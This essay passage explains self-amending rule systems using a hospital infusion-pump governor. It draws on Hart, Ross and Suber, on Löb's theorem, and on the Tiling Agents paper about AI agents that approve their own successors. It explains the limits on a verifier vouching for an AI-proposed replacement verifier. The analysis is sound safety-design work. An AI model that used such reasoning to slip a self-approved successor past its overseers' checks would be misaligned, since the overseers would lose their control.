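The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected step 1. Suber explains in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* that Hart objected because making a law is an act, not a deduction. For Hart, the authority of law rests ultimately on its acceptance by officials and the people it governs. Suber adds that step 1 would mean that no law is valid, because every valid rule would need an earlier valid rule behind it, and no legal system has an infinite history.

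Ross also argued that sentences referring to themselves are meaningless. In "this statement is false", any attempt to spell out what "this statement" refers to brings back the same words. Hart replied that a sentence can refer to itself meaningfully if it also refers to other things, as an amendment rule does when it covers a whole constitution. Ross later narrowed his claim to sentences that refer only to themselves, and Suber considers Hart's reply decisive.

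Suber accepts that self-amendment may involve a real contradiction, but denies that this makes it unlawful. Forty-seven of the 50 American states have used their constitutions' amendment clauses to amend those same clauses, and no court has struck down such a change for being contradictory.

Ross accepted that amendment rules change, and explained this by positing an unwritten higher rule that does not. Under this rule, people obey the current authority until it names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another. Suber finds no evidence that legal systems contain such a rule and regards it as a device to save Ross's theory. A governor that stores its meta-specification as data does have such a rule, in its program. The program reads the stored rule, applies it to the next proposal and, if that proposal replaces the rule, applies the new one from then on. Replacing the rule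 involves no contradiction because it only changes stored data, like changing a number in memory from 10 to 11.

Ross's puzzle therefore doesn't prevent anyone from building a self-amending governor, but the governor must delete the old rule when it installs the new one, for the reason Ratti gives. The unchanging program loop doesn't make the system safe, because it would apply any meta-specification, including one with no cap.

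### Why a verifier can't vouch for its own logic

The hospital faces a different limit when it wants to replace the verifier. Suppose the current verifier, V, accepts a controller only if given a proof in a formal system T that the controller is safe. An AI system offers a replacement, V′, which finds such proofs faster. Before V′ takes over, the governor wants a proof in T that every controller V′ accepts will be safe.

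T can prove that V′ accepts a controller only if T proves the controller safe. To conclude that the controller is safe, it also needs the statement "if T proves that this controller is safe, then it is safe". That seems obvious to anyone who trusts T, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, limits when T can prove it:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

The theorem applies to any system that can do enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. The proof uses a sentence L that states "if T proves L, then φ":

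1. Suppose T proves L. T can confirm this by checking the proof, so T also proves "T proves L". Combining this with L, T proves φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together with step 2, this gives "if T proves L, then φ", which is L.
4. So T proves L and, by step 1, T proves φ.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". If T is consistent, it doesn't prove φ, so it can't prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. It therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. For the pump, T can prove "if T proves this controller safe, then it is safe" only for controllers it can already prove safe. T therefore can't justify general approval of V′ for controllers that nobody has examined yet, even though V′ uses the same standard as V.

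*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem for AI agents that build their own successors. Each agent acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. It also has to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do, since building a more capable successor would be pointless if the agent could predict its every decision. The agent can prove that its successor will act only when it has a proof in the theory T that the action serves the goal, but it can't infer from this that the action will serve the goal.

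One partial solution uses a series of formal systems that starts with T0. T1 is T0 with the added assumption that everything T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T5 can approve a successor that reasons in T4. But each successor reasons in a weaker system than its predecessor, so after five replacements the agent reasons in T0 and can't approve another successor in this way.

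Another solution, called parametric polymorphism, lets every successor use the same system. It adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. If the successor proves that something holds for κ, its predecessor may conclude only that it holds for κ − 1, provided that κ is above zero. For example, if the successor proves that it will act safely for κ steps, the predecessor can count on only κ − 1 of them, but adding its own safe step brings the total back to κ. The drawback is that the agents can't prove they will be safe forever. People reasoning outside the system can see that κ could be any number, but the agents can't use that fact in their proofs.

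The paper extends its methods to uncertain environments only crudely and leaves open how a self-modifying agent should reason with probabilities. This matters for the pump because its deadline is probabilistic.

A governor can avoid much of the difficulty by requiring only a proof that V′ accepts no controllers except those V would also accept with enough time. That proof compares two programs and doesn't require T to prove its own soundness. Alternatively, the governor could let V′ search for proofs and check each one with a small, fixed checker. Neither arrangement lets the hospital adopt a stronger logic later without a decision from outside the system, and both still depend on people's reasons for trusting T. A proof in T of its own soundness would be a poor substitute for those reasons, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own soundness.

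### Which errors a fixed rule can afford

A mistake in a fixed rule at the top is harder to repair than one in the ordinary specification, because no permitted revision can correct it. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake.

If a fixed rule is too weak, the committee can add a stricter ordinary rule. Suppose the fixed maximum is 15 ml/h and a study finds that the drug is toxic above 13. The committee can add an ordinary cap of 12. A later committee might repeal that cap, but it protects patients in the meantime. However, no ordinary rule can loosen a fixed rule that is too strict. If the fixed maximum is 8 ml/h, a patient who needs 10 can't get it from this pump. The hospital can tolerate that error if it has another way to treat the patient.

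A fixed rule that requires an action is riskier than one that sets a limit. Suppose the rule requires the pump to deliver at least 2 ml/h whenever the patient's blood pressure is normal, and a patient turns out to be allergic to the drug. The pump can then meet the specification only by harming the patient. With a maximum rate, the pump can switch off without breaking the rule.

Fixed rules can also conflict with each other. In an example that Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen write in Alloy, a language for modelling software, Bob requires that people consent only to the processing of their own data, and Amy requires that any conceivable consent remain possible. Nobody notices that the two rules together allow no working system with more than one person. Dan then adds two different people, one of whom processes some data, which is reasonable but makes the specification invalid. If contributors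 could only add to the specification, nobody could fix this. If the definition of consent had been sealed, Amy's rule would have failed immediately.

These dangers grow with the number of fixed rules. If each rule has a 3% chance of containing a serious mistake, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is about 11% with four rules and 70% with forty. Four rules form 6 pairs that might conflict, few enough for people to examine by hand, while forty form 780. A small set of fixed rules also relies on fewer definitions and assumptions about the world, all of which must keep their meanings as long as the rules stay fixed.

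A small core leaves most of the specification to rules that the committee can repeal. For the pump, this drawback seems acceptable. The maximum of 15 ml/h and the requirement that some limit always exists are worth making permanent if clinicians understand the drug's dangers well. The 10% cap is a judgement about how much change is prudent and should be open to revision, but only by a body other than the one it restrains.

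The hospital could start with a small core of fixed rules and add others after years of use. A rule can be repealed until it joins the core, but adding it too early could make an untested mistake permanent. Sui's developers can similarly tighten the limits on upgrades but never loosen them. Suber describes another one-way change using Hart's distinction between a "self-embracing" power, which can permanently limit itself, and a "continuing" power, which can't. A self-embracing power can turn into a continuing one, but the reverse is impossible.

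Some writers hold that every system of rules must have an unchangeable core. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* attributes this view to Nikolas Roos and replies that it reflects a practical reluctance to change rather than a logical requirement. Suber argues that law can tolerate paradox but not immutability, and that courts usually approve changes even to clauses written to be unchangeable. The hospital could likewise replace its governor with one that has different rules. It should then record a new S0 and treat the old guarantees as ended, because no proof about the old governor covers the new one.
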